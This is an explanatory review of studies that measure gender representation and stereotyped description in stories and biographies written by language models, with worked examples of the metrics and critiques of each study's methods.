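The stories have more women than either baseline in all three jobs. Men make up 1% of nurses, 15% of lawyers and 40% of bartenders in the stories, against 15%, 60% and 45% in the workforce, so the average deviation from the workforce is (−14 − 45 − 5) / 3, or about −21 percentage points. Yet the stories rank the jobs exactly as people's beliefs do (nurse, lawyer, bartender, from lowest male share to highest), which gives a tau of 1. In the workforce, women make up a larger share of bartenders than of lawyers, so one of the three pairs is in the opposite order and tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33.

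The real rankings showed the same pattern, though less clearly. For GPT-4o mini, tau was 0.67 with people's beliefs and 0.59 with labour statistics. Ignoring ties, this means the model's ranking put about 84% of pairs in the same order as the beliefs and about 80% in the same order as the statistics. For all ten models, tau was higher with the beliefs than with the statistics, by between 0.03 (GPT-4o) and 0.12 (Gemini 1.5 Pro).

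The stories' strong resemblance to both rankings is hard to dispute, but the evidence that they match beliefs more closely than facts is weaker. The differences are small, and seven of the ten models come from Google, so they hardly count as ten independent confirmations. Coarse labour categories may also lower the labour ranking's agreement with the stories. If "writer" and "author" share one official figure, for example, the labour ranking contains a tie that the separate ratings don't have.

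### Jobs with a single gender

Spillner found a similar surplus of women in an older model, GPT-3.5, which wrote stories about "a day in the life" of someone in each of the 66 jobs. In a sample of 27 stories per job, 1,171 main characters were women (66%) and 609 were men. The expected share of women for this list of jobs was 50%.

The surplus came from particular jobs. In all but five of the stereotypically female jobs, every character was a woman. The stereotypically male jobs divided into three groups:

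- Carpenters, butchers and bartenders, among others, were even more male than in people's ratings.
- Bankers, chefs, pilots and professors were close to evenly split.
- Astronauts, attorneys, dentists, doctors and research scientists were at least 80% women.

*LLM Bias Evaluation* (2024) reports much the same division for Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. In the models' text, men were 0% to 5% of nurses, receptionists and cashiers, and in most cases 95% to 100% of butchers, farmers and firefighters. In prestigious jobs, the share of women was well above their share of the workforce. Only 1% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's lawyers and 6% of its CEOs were men, compared with 61% and 69% in the labour statistics.

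The models put women in high-status jobs that people think of as male, but they didn't put men in nursing, and they gave most manual jobs to men. This pattern fits Gadhia and colleagues' finding that mentioning a university degree in the prompt doubled the odds of a female character. It also explains how a story collection can have a large majority of female characters and still be full of stereotypes.

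Averages alone can hide how little gender varies within each job. Van der Linden and colleagues collected more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 US occupations from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium. In the median occupation, the more common gender made up 100% of profiles for both DeepSeek and Mistral, 99% for GPT-4 and 89% for Gemini.

They also measured variety with entropy, which for a share p of women is

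H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy of the gender split is 1 when women and men each make up half, 0.72 when the split is 80 to 20, and 0 when everyone has the same gender. The average across occupations was 0.66 in the labour statistics, but 0.45 for Gemini, 0.30 for GPT-4 and 0.15 for Mistral.

The single gender usually matched the occupation's real majority. It was the opposite gender in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, and 20 of those reversals were towards women. For example, women are 23% of US chefs but were 59% to 100% of the chefs in the profiles, depending on the model.

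The study by Van der Linden and colleagues is less useful for judging whether models lean towards women or men overall. It estimates that, at the median share of women in the workforce, GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek put women 7 to 11 points above the labour statistics, and Gemini puts them 8 points below. The estimate for all four models combined is 6 points below, which is difficult to reconcile with three of the four being above. The prompt also asked for a profile with a gender field, so the models had to state a gender.

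If a model gives most jobs a single gender, the total share of women depends heavily on the list of jobs and may not describe the model very well. A model that makes every office worker a woman and every manual worker a man would produce 75% women on a list of 30 office jobs and 10 manual ones, but 25% if those numbers were reversed.

### Stories that name no job

When the prompt doesn't mention a job, stories can lean male instead. In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) asked five models for a short story in words that a three-year-old would understand. The simplest prompt did not say who should be in the story. The researchers counted gendered words and names in each story and subtracted the female share from the male share. The average difference for GPT-4o was 0.43, meaning about 72% of the gendered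 words were male. The figure was 73% for GPT-4o mini and around 70% for two larger versions of DeepSeek-R1. Only the smallest version of DeepSeek-R1 was close to even, at 47%, and its stories also received the lowest quality ratings.

These are shares of gendered words, not of characters. If a story uses ten male words for a boy and two female words for his mother, 83% of its gendered words are male even though it has one character of each gender. Still, an imbalance this large across nearly 29,000 stories probably reflects who the stories were about.

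Masoudian and colleagues also found that the male lean shrank when the prompt asked for a trait such as "caring" or "reckless". With one trait, GPT-4o's difference fell from 0.43 to 0.28. They attribute this to the traits, but the prompts with traits also added that the story "should be about humans". Stories for small children are often about animals. If the simplest prompt produced many animals and the models made most of them male, the switch to humans could explain part of the drop.

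Finkley, Li and Walsh's study of animal stories makes that explanation plausible. The table below compares the models' 23,800 stories with the ones people wrote. The last column gives the share of masculine characters after excluding neutral stories. That share is 40.6 / (40.6 + 2.2), or 95%, for all models together and 39.8 / (39.8 + 13.4), or 75%, for people.

| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Masculine share of gendered characters |
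|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 78% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 97% |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 95% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 75% |

Few of the animals were feminine. Of 3,400 stories about bears, eight had a feminine bear. More than half of the feminine animals were cats, and all nine of Mistral's feminine characters were cats.

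The human baseline is imperfect. The participants were readers of *The Pudding*, a data journalism outlet, who chose to take part, and they may not write like the general public. They also saw only one of the four settings, in which the animal goes to the river. In that setting, the models' stories were 65.6% neutral, 31.6% masculine and 2.8% feminine, so feminine animals were a little under five times as common in people's stories as in the models'. *Neutrality Bites* reports a sixfold difference, but it compares people's river stories with the models' stories from all four settings.

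### Does neutrality hide the bias?

One paper argues that developers who steer models towards neutral language may make female characters disappear while male ones remain. Part of this argument is clearly right, because it follows from the counts. Masculine characters appear in 40.6% of the models' stories and 39.8% of people's, so anyone who compared only those figures would conclude that models and people behave alike. The imbalance appears only when the neutral stories are excluded.

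The stronger claim is that neutrality makes the imbalance worse, and the river stories allow a rough test of it. Models gave the animal a gender in 34.4% of their stories, and people did so in 53.2% of theirs. The animal was feminine in 2.8% of the models' stories and 13.4% of people's, a gap of 10.6 points. About a quarter of the gendered animals in people's stories were feminine. If the models had kept that share, 8.7% of their stories would have had a feminine animal. By this estimate, the models' extra neutral stories account for 4.7 points of the gap. The other 5.9 points arise because the models chose "he" far more often than people did when they gave the animal a gender.

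The more neutral models do not have a stronger masculine lean either. OLMo 3 was the most neutral of the six, and its split among gendered characters was the closest to people's. GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and had one of the most lopsided splits. Mistral, however, was very neutral, and its gendered characters were almost all masculine. Kendall's tau between the two columns is about −0.3, which is slightly against the claim, but six models are far too few to settle it.

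Neutral language would remove feminine characters in particular if models used "it" mainly where a writer would otherwise have used "she". The best evidence for this is that, in the river stories, models gave no gender to 88.6% of cats, compared with 52.7% in people's stories, but were less neutral than people about dogs (35.9% against 43.3%). However, people made only 16.3% of cats feminine, not much more than the 12.7% for dogs, so the treatment of cats can explain only a small part of the missing feminine characters.

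A better test would compare the same model before and after training that encourages neutral wording. Finkley, Li and Walsh only speculate that developers did such training. Their data support the more modest conclusion that a large share of neutral characters is not evidence that a model treats women and men equally when it does assign a gender.

### Why the results point in different directions

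Three of these tests included GPT-4o. In its stories about people with jobs, men's share of the characters was 19 percentage points lower than their share of the workforce. In its stories for three-year-olds, about 72% of the gendered words were male. In its animal stories, there were about 14 masculine characters for every feminine one. OpenAI updated GPT-4o over time, so the three groups may have used different versions, but a difference between models is unlikely to explain a reversal this large.

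The prompts are a more likely explanation for the difference. A job title may trigger habits in a model that a bear does not, as Finkley, Li and Walsh suspected when they chose animals. Human books are another possible explanation. *Neutrality Bites* cites research finding that female human characters became steadily more common in twentieth-century children's literature, while female animals did not. A model that learned from such books would also make its animals more male than its people.

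The counting methods differ too. Chen and colleagues used the main character's name, Masoudian and colleagues used all the gendered words in a story, and Finkley, Li and Walsh used the animal's pronouns. The studies also compare their counts with different baselines. If two thirds of characters are women, women are overrepresented when half of the jobs are stereotypically male, but they would be underrepresented in a set of stories about nurses.

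None of these groups varied the job, the species and the counting method separately, so how much each contributes is unknown. In an inexpensive experiment, a researcher could ask one model for stories about a nurse, a bear, a bear who works as a nurse, and a person with no stated job, then label them all the same way. If the model made the working bear female and the plain bear male, the job title would have more influence than the species.

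### Models released in 2026

The newest models in these counts date from 2025, and the closest evidence for later models is about names. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using prompts as simple as "Write a story". The name Elias appeared in 26.5% of the stories, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. Most readers would probably take Elias for a man and the other two for women, so neither gender is nearly absent. But one story can contain several of these names, and some may belong to minor characters, so these percentages don't show the share of women.

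Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, tracked the names that successive Claude models gave to invented experts, using 30 prompts per model. "Elena Vasquez" appeared in 66% of the answers from Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. The name appeared less often in three 2026 models, at 23% for Opus 4.6, 10% for Opus 4.7 and 6% for Sonnet 4.6. Brzozowski and Chung did not count the experts' genders, so the later models could have invented fewer women or given them other names.

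Stock names like these make it harder to compare versions of a model. If one name appears in two thirds of the answers and the next version drops it, the share of women could change a lot even if the model otherwise treats gender the same way. Researchers can check for this by listing the most common names and recalculating the share without them.

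## Lucy and Bamman's comparison of how characters are described

Two models can write about women equally often and still describe them very differently. Lucy and Bamman compared GPT-3's feminine and masculine characters by the topics of their stories and by the verbs and adjectives used for the main character.

### The stories and their controls

The prompts came from 402 books, which included Pulitzer Prize winners, bestsellers, fiction from around the English-speaking world, and books from the Black Book Interactive Project, a digital archive of African American fiction. A program identified 2,154 main characters, defined as those who were among the most frequently mentioned 2% in their book and had at least 50 mentions. For each character, Lucy and Bamman drew 10 sentences at random from the narration. Each sentence had to be longer than three tokens and contain only one character's name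 and no feminine or masculine pronouns.

GPT-3 continued each sentence five times at a temperature of 0.9, producing 107,700 stories (2,154 × 10 × 5). The stories average about 1,500 tokens, much longer than the three-sentence animal stories or 300-word narratives of later studies.

Lucy and Bamman also took the passage that follows each prompt sentence in the original book and cut it to the average length of GPT-3's stories from that prompt. These excerpts show how a novelist continued the same sentence about the same character. GPT-3's training text may have included some of the novels, so the excerpts aren't a fully independent baseline.

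Lucy and Bamman compared the stories about women with those about men twice, first in all the stories and then only in matched pairs of stories that share a prompt. The matched pairs contain 7,334 stories, about 7% of the total.

### Topics

A topic model sorts words into groups that tend to occur in the same texts. It treats each text as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a set of words with different probabilities. The program first assigns words to topics at random. It then goes through the words many times, and tends to move each one to a topic that is already common in that text and already includes the same word elsewhere. Researchers don't specify the topics in advance, but name each group based on its most probable words.

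Lucy and Bamman trained a model with 50 topics on the stories and book excerpts together, after removing the characters' names. For each topic t they calculated

ΔT(t) = P(t | feminine) − P(t | masculine)

where P(t | feminine) is the topic's average share of the stories with a feminine main character. If the family topic made up 4% of women's stories and 3% of men's, the difference would be 0.01. The table shows the topics with the largest differences.

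| Topic | Some of its most probable words | All stories | Matched stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | really, time, want, going, feel | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Family | baby, sister, child, girl, mom | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Appearance | woman, girl, hair, face, eyes | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Politics | people, country, government, president | −0.008 | −0.003 |
| War | men, soldiers, general, enemy | −0.008 | −0.006 |
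| Machines | plane, ship, pilot, computer | −0.008 | −0.004 |

The shares of the 50 topics add up to 1, so an average topic has a share of 0.02. The family difference is substantial by comparison, at 70% of an average topic's share in all stories and 35% in the matched ones. It is hard to see in a single story, because the matched difference of 0.007 is only about ten words in a story of 1,500 tokens. Lucy and Bamman report only the differences, so it is unclear whether the family topic doubled in women's stories or rose by a tenth. The averages could also come from a few stories that are entirely about family.

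Matching halved the family difference and cut the politics difference by more than half, but the appearance difference hardly changed. Some of the family and politics differences therefore probably came from the prompts, because novelists also put women and men in different situations. But the matched stories also involve different characters, mostly ones whose gender isn't clear from their names, and GPT-3 may have written about those characters in a less stereotyped way.

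Across the 50 topics, the differences in all stories and in matched stories had a correlation of 0.91. The correlation between GPT-3's stories and the book excerpts was 0.84. Both figures show that the same topics leaned the same way, but a correlation does not measure the size of the differences. If matching had cut every difference to a tenth, the first correlation would have been 1. The shared opening sentences also raise the second correlation, because they push a story and its excerpt towards the same topic.

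Part of the difference may come from gendered nouns in the topics' word lists. The family topic includes "sister", "girl" and "mom", the appearance topic includes "woman" and "girl", and the war topic includes "men". A story about a woman will tend to contain "woman" and "girl" more often whatever she does in it, and when the whole difference is about ten words, a few such nouns could account for much of it. The words listed for politics and machines are not gendered, but those topics have the smallest matched differences in the table. The life topic has the largest difference and its listed words are not gendered either, but using "really", "want" and "going" more often in stories about women matches no obvious stereotype. Recalculating the topics without gendered nouns would show how much of the pattern remains.

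Lucy and Bamman also looked at prompts that already had a strong family or politics topic (a share above 0.15). GPT-3 continued the family topic more when the main character was feminine, and the politics topic more when the character was masculine. However, the politics prompts about women and men may have differed in other ways.

### From words to scores

Topics describe the whole story, including what happens to characters other than the main one. To see how the main characters were described, Lucy and Bamman used a program that analyses grammar to collect the verbs each character was the subject of and the adjectives that described them. From "Maya hesitated", for example, it would take "hesitated". They left out words from the prompt.

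They then scored each of these words against lexicons, which are fixed lists of words taken to express one quality:

- **Appearance:** 201 words from lists for "beautiful" and "sexual".
- **Intellect:** 98 words from categories that contain the word "intellectual".
- **Power:** 113 words for "strong" and "dominant", set against 141 words for "weak", "dependent", "submissive" and "afraid".

Lucy and Bamman used word vectors to measure similarity to the listed words. They chose not to count how often the listed words occur because very common words such as "want" would dominate the count, and related words not on the list would be missed. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents how a word is used, so words from similar contexts have similar vectors. Lucy and Bamman trained vectors of 100 numbers each on the stories and books.

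The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The cosine of two word vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite. A word's appearance score is its average cosine with all 201 words on the appearance list, and its intellect score is calculated the same way with the intellect list.

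This method works badly for power, because opposites occur in similar sentences ("she felt strong", "she felt weak") and so have similar vectors. Lucy and Bamman therefore used a method from An, Kwak and Ahn (2018), in *SemAxis*, which subtracts one end of a scale from the other. If A is the list of strong words and B the list of weak ones, the score of word x is

S(x) = cos(x, mean of A − mean of B)

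An invented example with two numbers per word shows why the subtraction helps. If "strong" is (12, 5) and "weak" is (12, −5), their cosine similarity is (144 − 25) / 169 = 0.70, so the two opposites look alike. Subtracting "weak" from "strong" cancels the large first number they share and leaves an axis of (0, 10).

| Word | Vector | Cosine with "strong" | Score on the power axis |
|---|---|---|---|
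| commanded | (4, 3) | 0.97 | 0.6 |
| waited | (5, 0) | 0.92 | 0 |
| trembled | (4, −3) | 0.51 | −0.6 |

When power is measured only by similarity to "strong", "waited" scores nearly as high as "commanded", and even "trembled" scores fairly high. The axis instead puts "commanded" and "trembled" on opposite sides of zero.

Finally, Lucy and Bamman standardised the scores (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation) and averaged them over all the words attached to characters of each gender. A score of zero is therefore the average for this collection of words, and a character who scores zero could still be strong or weak.

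### Appearance, power and intellect

Feminine characters scored higher on appearance and masculine characters scored higher on power. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001) in the books, in all of GPT-3's stories and in the matched stories. With this much text, even a tiny difference can be significant, and Lucy and Bamman show the sizes of the differences only in a graph of standardised scores.

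Lucy and Bamman had described a stereotype of strong, intelligent men who are natural leaders, but GPT-3's feminine characters usually had the highest intellect scores. The matched stories showed no significant difference in intellect. Their smaller sample doesn't fully explain this, since appearance and power differed significantly in the same stories. Lucy and Bamman suggest that intellect may depend more on a story's other content than on gender.

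Characters in the novels scored higher on power and intellect than GPT-3's characters, but the gaps between women and men were similar. On the three scores, GPT-3 seems to have reproduced the gender gaps in published fiction without making them much larger.

### What the word lists measure

The word lists behind Lucy and Bamman's scores only roughly match the scores' names. Most of the lists come from *Shirtless and Dangerous* (Fast, Vachovsky and Bernstein, 2016), a study of amateur fiction on the website Wattpad. Fast and colleagues took the 2,000 most common verbs and adjectives on the site and paid three people to judge how strongly each word related to a topic such as "weak" or "sexual". They added a word to a topic's list if most of the judges called it related or strongly related. Lucy and Bamman's appearance score uses the "sexual" list, which includes "kiss" and "flirt", so it partly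 measures romance.

Fast and colleagues counted the listed words directly and found the reverse of Lucy and Bamman's result for appearance. Adjusted for how often each gender appeared, words in the "beautiful" category were 1.06 times as common for male characters as for female ones, and words in the "sexual" category were 1.22 times as common. Women were far more often called "beautiful" itself, but men were more often called "hot", "cute" and "dreamy". The researchers wondered whether fan fiction about gay relationships explained the male lean in the "beautiful" category, but they found it in every genre on the site. The "sexual" category leaned female in four genres, including general and historical fiction, so genre may matter more for that category. Lucy and Bamman measured similarity to the listed words instead of counting them, which could also contribute to the reversal. Counting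 the words in GPT-3's stories would test that.

The power score has better support than the other two. Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz (2024), in *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset*, tested both scoring methods on words that people had rated for how positive, active and powerful they sound. For the powerful–weak ratings, the axis method had a correlation of 0.76 with people's judgments, compared with 0.34 for average similarity. Lucy and Bamman used average similarity for appearance and intellect. The test may understate how well it works for those two scores, because all three rated qualities have clear opposites, and average similarity has the most trouble with such qualities.

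How well an axis works also depends on the words at its ends. An and colleagues built axes to separate positive words from negative ones and measured how often a random positive word scored above a random negative word, where guessing would give 50%. The result was 92.4% for an axis from "bad" to "good", but only 67.2% for one from "evil" to "happy". Using long word lists doesn't necessarily work better, since axes built from the extremes of two existing sentiment lexicons reached 77.8% and 67.5%.

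In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) found similar instability in a test more closely related to gender bias. Using word vectors trained on book reviews, they measured how similar several lists of female words from earlier studies were to a set of unpleasant words. The lists gave similar results in reviews of romances but widely different results in reviews of history and biography. They also found stereotypes within published lists, such as "mom" and "mum" among the words for domestic work.

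A related problem could affect the power score, because word vectors reflect all of a word's contexts, including nearby pronouns. In Wattpad stories, writers use "weak" words about women 1.73 times as often as about men, and "strong" words about men about twice as often as about women. If the novels and GPT-3's stories have a similar pattern, the axis from weak to strong would also run partly from "she" to "he". A word such as "giggled" could then score as weak mainly because writers use it about women. Lucy and Bamman could have tested for this by swapping the pronouns in a random half of the texts before training the vectors. Without such a test, it is unclear how much of the gap in power scores reflects power rather than the pronouns near each word.

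### Trying to change the descriptions

Lucy and Bamman then asked whether different prompts could produce stronger or more intellectual characters. They selected two groups from their existing prompts. In one, the character was the subject of a verb that implies power over someone or something, according to a lexicon made for studying films. In the other, the character was the subject of a verb of thinking, such as "summarize", "interpret" or "critique", taken from a classification that teachers use to assess learning.

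Prompts with thinking verbs led to characters with higher intellect scores, but prompts with high-power verbs did not lead to a similar rise in power. Even after a high-power verb, characters who weren't masculine had less power on average than masculine characters had across all prompts.

This doesn't show that GPT-3 is hard to prompt into writing powerful women. The power verbs and the power score came from different lexicons with different purposes, and a verb can give a character power in one sentence ("Maya interrupted the driver") without making her strong or dominant in the next 1,500 tokens. Lucy and Bamman also chose among existing sentences instead of changing only the verb in a fixed one, so the prompts differed in other ways too. They conclude that more targeted prompts may be needed to override the usual difference in power, but they did not test any, such as "she is the most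 feared general in the country," which might have worked.

### Did the pronoun or the plot come first?

Matching rules out the prompt as the source of a difference, but it doesn't show that the pronoun changed the story, because GPT-3 writes from left to right and may have written some of the plot before the first "he" or "she".

Suppose GPT-3 continues a sentence about someone called Rowan by starting a family plot half the time and a war plot the other half, before using any pronoun. It then writes "she" in 80% of the family plots and 20% of the war plots, and "he" in the rest, and the pronoun has no influence on the text that follows. Of the stories that say "she", 80% will be about family, compared with 20% of those that say "he". The matched stories would differ by 60 percentage points, even though the pronoun caused none of that difference.

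The one pair of stories Lucy and Bamman published suggests that the pronoun often comes early. In the two continuations about Douloti, "he" is the second word GPT-3 wrote and "she" is the third, so almost no plot could develop before the pronoun. One pair is weak evidence, but it would be easy to count the words before the first pronoun in all 7,334 stories.

Experiments on later models indicate that a character's gender and the content of the story influence each other. Masoudian and colleagues put traits in the prompt and measured the male share of gendered words in the resulting stories. With GPT-4o, that share was about 15 percentage points lower for traits that psychologists associate with women, such as empathy, than for traits associated with men, such as assertiveness. The difference was about 18 points for the largest DeepSeek-R1 model they tested and under 2 points for the smallest.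 Because the traits were already in the prompt, they must have influenced the gender.

*Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite direction by asking 16 models for bedtime stories with prompts that differed only in whether the child was a daughter or a son. Stories for sons had 8.5% more words about agency (such as achieving and taking charge) and 6.7% fewer about communion (such as warmth and caring). The gendered word must have caused these differences, because nothing else in the prompts changed. However, that word described the listener, and the researchers counted words about every character, so the result is only indirect evidence about what happens after a model calls its main character "she".

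A more direct test would interrupt a story just before its first pronoun, force "she" in some continuations and "he" in others, and compare what follows. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, developed a precise version of this idea. They treat sampling as a fixed rule plus random noise. At each step, the model picks the token t with the highest value of

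log p(t) + u(t)

where p(t) is the token's probability and u(t) is a random number from a particular distribution. The results follow the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. But a researcher who saves the random numbers can change one earlier word, replay the rest with the same luck, and see what would have happened.

They tried this on a story by Llama 3 about a Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure and loses everything. When the name was changed to Maeve, the replayed story began identically, but later the captain was reunited with a lost love. Even changing one woman's name to another can alter a plot, so a test of "he" against "she" would need averages over many stories.

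Chatzi and colleagues also had Llama 3 invent census records for 114 people. The women and men had the same median income. When the researchers changed each person's sex and replayed the record, most incomes stayed the same or moved in a stereotyped direction, down for men who became women and up for women who became men. In this small sample, comparing the two groups missed an effect that appeared when each person's sex was changed. Comparisons of matched stories could likewise understate or overstate an effect.

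Lucy and Bamman did not run an experiment of this kind, and they recommend causal methods for future work. Their main conclusion, that GPT-3 has "internally linked stereotypical contexts to gender", doesn't depend on one, because it would be true whether "she" led to a family plot or a family plot led to "she". It is also safe to say that the differences in topic do not come only from the prompts. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that GPT-3 gave a character less power because it had made her a woman.

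### Traits the text only implies

Scores based on verbs and adjectives can miss a stereotype that no single word expresses. Huang, Brahman and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference*, give the example of "women cry", which implies that women are emotionally weak without using the word "weak". They used COMeT, a model trained to guess the unstated causes and effects of everyday events, to detect such implications.

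They trained GPT-2 further on 98,161 very short human-written stories, then had it write 9,796 new ones from titles, averaging about 37 tokens each. They treated the most frequently mentioned character as the protagonist and used pronouns to determine that character's gender. They then replaced names and pronouns with neutral placeholders before giving each sentence to COMeT. For "Protagonist made spaghetti for CharacterA", COMeT inferred that the protagonist was friendly and wanted to feed someone.

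Huang and colleagues scored the inferred traits with much the same lexicons as Lucy and Bamman. Female protagonists again scored higher on appearance, and the gap was wider in GPT-2's stories than in human ones. Female protagonists' inferred motives more often concerned family, the body and sex, while male protagonists' motives more often concerned money, power, leisure and risk, though the link between men and risk appeared only in GPT-2's stories. Contrary to expectation, women's and men's own feelings were about equally positive and intense overall.

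They also trained a classifier to predict the protagonist's gender from COMeT's inferences alone. It was right 68.15% of the time, which they took as evidence of significant implicit bias. How much better this is than chance depends on the mix of stories in the test set. GPT-2 had written 3,619 stories with male protagonists and 2,078 with female ones. If the test set had the same mix, predicting "male" every time would be right 63.5% of the time, less than five points below the classifier. The gap would be 18 points if the test set had equal numbers of men and women. COMeT may also have its own stereotypes about who does activities such as making spaghetti, even when the names are hidden.

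The study's results on intellect contradict Lucy and Bamman's, with male protagonists scoring higher in both GPT-2's stories and the human ones. The studies differed in the model, the length of the stories and the word vectors as well as in method, so the contradiction doesn't establish that the bias against women's intellect is hidden in what stories imply. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* compares the methods more directly by applying both to the same stories by people and GPT-3.5. Explicit words and COMeT's inferences gave largely the same gender differences, including higher appearance scores for women. The methods agreed least in how they ranked groups of stories on appearance and intellect, so part of the contradiction may come from the choice of method.

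## Later comparisons of description

Lucy and Bamman could compare women and men from identical prompts in only about 7% of their stories, because most of their prompts contained a name that suggested a gender. Mickel and colleagues left names out. Every biography of a surgeon in their study answers the same request, so all the surgeons are comparable, whichever gender the model chose. Their method, GAS(P), has four steps:

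1. Generate texts about each occupation with no gender in the prompt, and more texts with the gender stated.
2. Label the gender of the person in each text whose prompt left it out.
3. Find the words that mark women and the words that mark men, separately for each kind of prompt, and measure how close the lists are to each other.
4. Group the words by meaning and compare the groups with stereotypes that social scientists have described.

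The third step tests whether the women a model invents by itself resemble the women it writes on request.

### Finding the words that mark a gender

A word marks women in an occupation if it is more common in the texts about women than chance would explain. The test compares the word's odds in the two sets of texts (its count divided by the count of all other words):

z = (log odds in women's texts − log odds in men's texts) / σ

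Here σ is the standard error of the difference, roughly √(1/a + 1/b) for a word that occurs a times in women's texts and b times in men's. A word with a z of at least 1.96 counts as marked.

Before calculating z, the method adds extra occurrences to both counts, based on how common the word is elsewhere, so that a rare word doesn't pass because of a few uses. Suppose the two sets of texts are equally long, and "mentor" occurs 40 times for women and 15 times for men. With 10 added to each count, the difference in log odds is about log(50/25) = 0.69, σ is 0.245, and z is 2.8, so "mentor" marks women. Another word occurs three times for women and never for men. With 2 added to each count, its z is only 1.1, so it does not mark women.

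An older version of the method took the extra counts from the generated texts alone and tended to flag words such as "the" and "be". Mickel and colleagues weighted general English at 85% and the generated texts at 15%, which removed most of these words.

With thousands of words to test, some will pass the 1.96 threshold by chance. The comparison with the prompted texts helps guard against this, because words that passed by chance are no more likely to resemble the women's list than the men's.

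### Measuring how close the lists are

The distance between two words is 1 minus the cosine of their word vectors, so it is 0 for identical words and larger for words used in different contexts. To get from words to lists, the method uses the Chamfer distance:

CH(C, T) = (1/|C|) Σ min d(c, t)

For each word c in list C, it finds the closest word t in list T, then averages those smallest distances. (Mickel and colleagues' first draft has the same formula under the name "subset similarity metric".) The bias score of a list C is

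CH(C, prompted women) − CH(C, prompted men)

A negative score means the list is closer to the words used for women when the prompt states their gender, and a positive score means it is closer to the words used for men. The words in this example come from GPT-4o-mini's descriptions of engineers, but the distances are invented. "Empowered" and "young" mark women when the prompt gives no gender.

| | "awards" (prompted women) | "underserved" (prompted women) | "tackling" (prompted men) | "venture" (prompted men) |
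|---|---|---|---|---|
| "empowered" | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| "young" | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The smallest distances to the women's list are 0.4 and 0.6, which average 0.5. The smallest distances to the men's list are 0.6 and 0.7, which average 0.65. The score is 0.5 − 0.65 = −0.15, so these words are closer on average to the words for prompted women.

For reusing the score, the formula is more reliable than the pseudocode in the paper's appendix. The pseudocode doesn't reset the smallest distance before it moves on to the men's list, so it could never produce a negative score. The published scores for women are negative, which suggests that the error is only in the pseudocode.

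### What Mickel and colleagues found

The study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on 63 occupations. Fewer than 36 occupations per model had enough women and enough men for this comparison. In all of them, when the prompt did not specify gender, the words used for women were closer than the words used for men to those used when the prompt asked for a woman. Across occupations, the difference between women's and men's scores was very unlikely to be due to chance in all three models (p < 10⁻¹⁵). The models described women and men differently even though women outnumbered men in most occupations.

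The score doesn't show how much of this difference is stereotype. Mickel and colleagues removed pronouns from the lists before scoring, but left in some first names and words such as "woman", "female" and "male". The paper prints two of GPT-3.5's biographies of surgeons, one from a prompt that asked for a woman and one from a prompt that didn't, and both surgeons are called Sarah. If "Sarah" marks women in both lists, its distance is 0, and it moves the score towards women even if the rest of the text is the same for everyone. The labelling method also counts the words "female" and "male", so the lists were almost bound to differ on them.

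The word groups are better evidence. The researchers removed names and sorted the remaining marked words into 1,500 clusters. They then examined 30 clusters that were at least 50% more common for one gender and appeared in at least three occupations in every model. Clusters containing "yoga", "empathy", "passion", "inspire", "awards", "diversity" and "advocate" were more common for women, and one containing "sports" and "basketball" was more common for men. Names and grammar can't explain these differences. Another cluster contained "woman" and "female" and had no male counterpart, which suggests that the models' text explicitly identifies workers as women more often than as men.

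The paper also reports that 1,346 of the 1,500 clusters were at least 50% more common for one gender. That number is less striking than it seems, because the analysis included only words that differed between women and men.

The gap between the scores for women and men was wider in GPT-4o-mini than in GPT-3.5. Mickel and colleagues conclude that the newer model may have amplified the bias. The evidence that the gap widened is much weaker than the evidence for the gap itself, with p-values of 0.034 for women and 0.037 for men and no correction for running two tests. The set of eligible occupations also varied between models. Differences in text length could also have contributed. In the published examples, GPT-4o-mini writes longer biographies than GPT-3.5, and its lists of marked words for software engineers are longer. More text makes it easier for the same word to reach significance under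 both kinds of prompt, which would raise the overlap between the lists even if the model's stereotypes stayed the same. Cutting all biographies to the same length would test this.

As with Lucy and Bamman's matched stories, the content may have affected which gender the model used. Llama 3.1's biography of a software engineer called Alex Chen describes "a creative genius" with "insatiable curiosity" well before the first "he", and that description may have made "he" more likely.

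### Who has power over whom

Lucy and Bamman's power score averages verbs and adjectives without regard to the other people in the story. It therefore would not show when a brave and clever character is still the patient, the pupil or the person who can't pay the bill.

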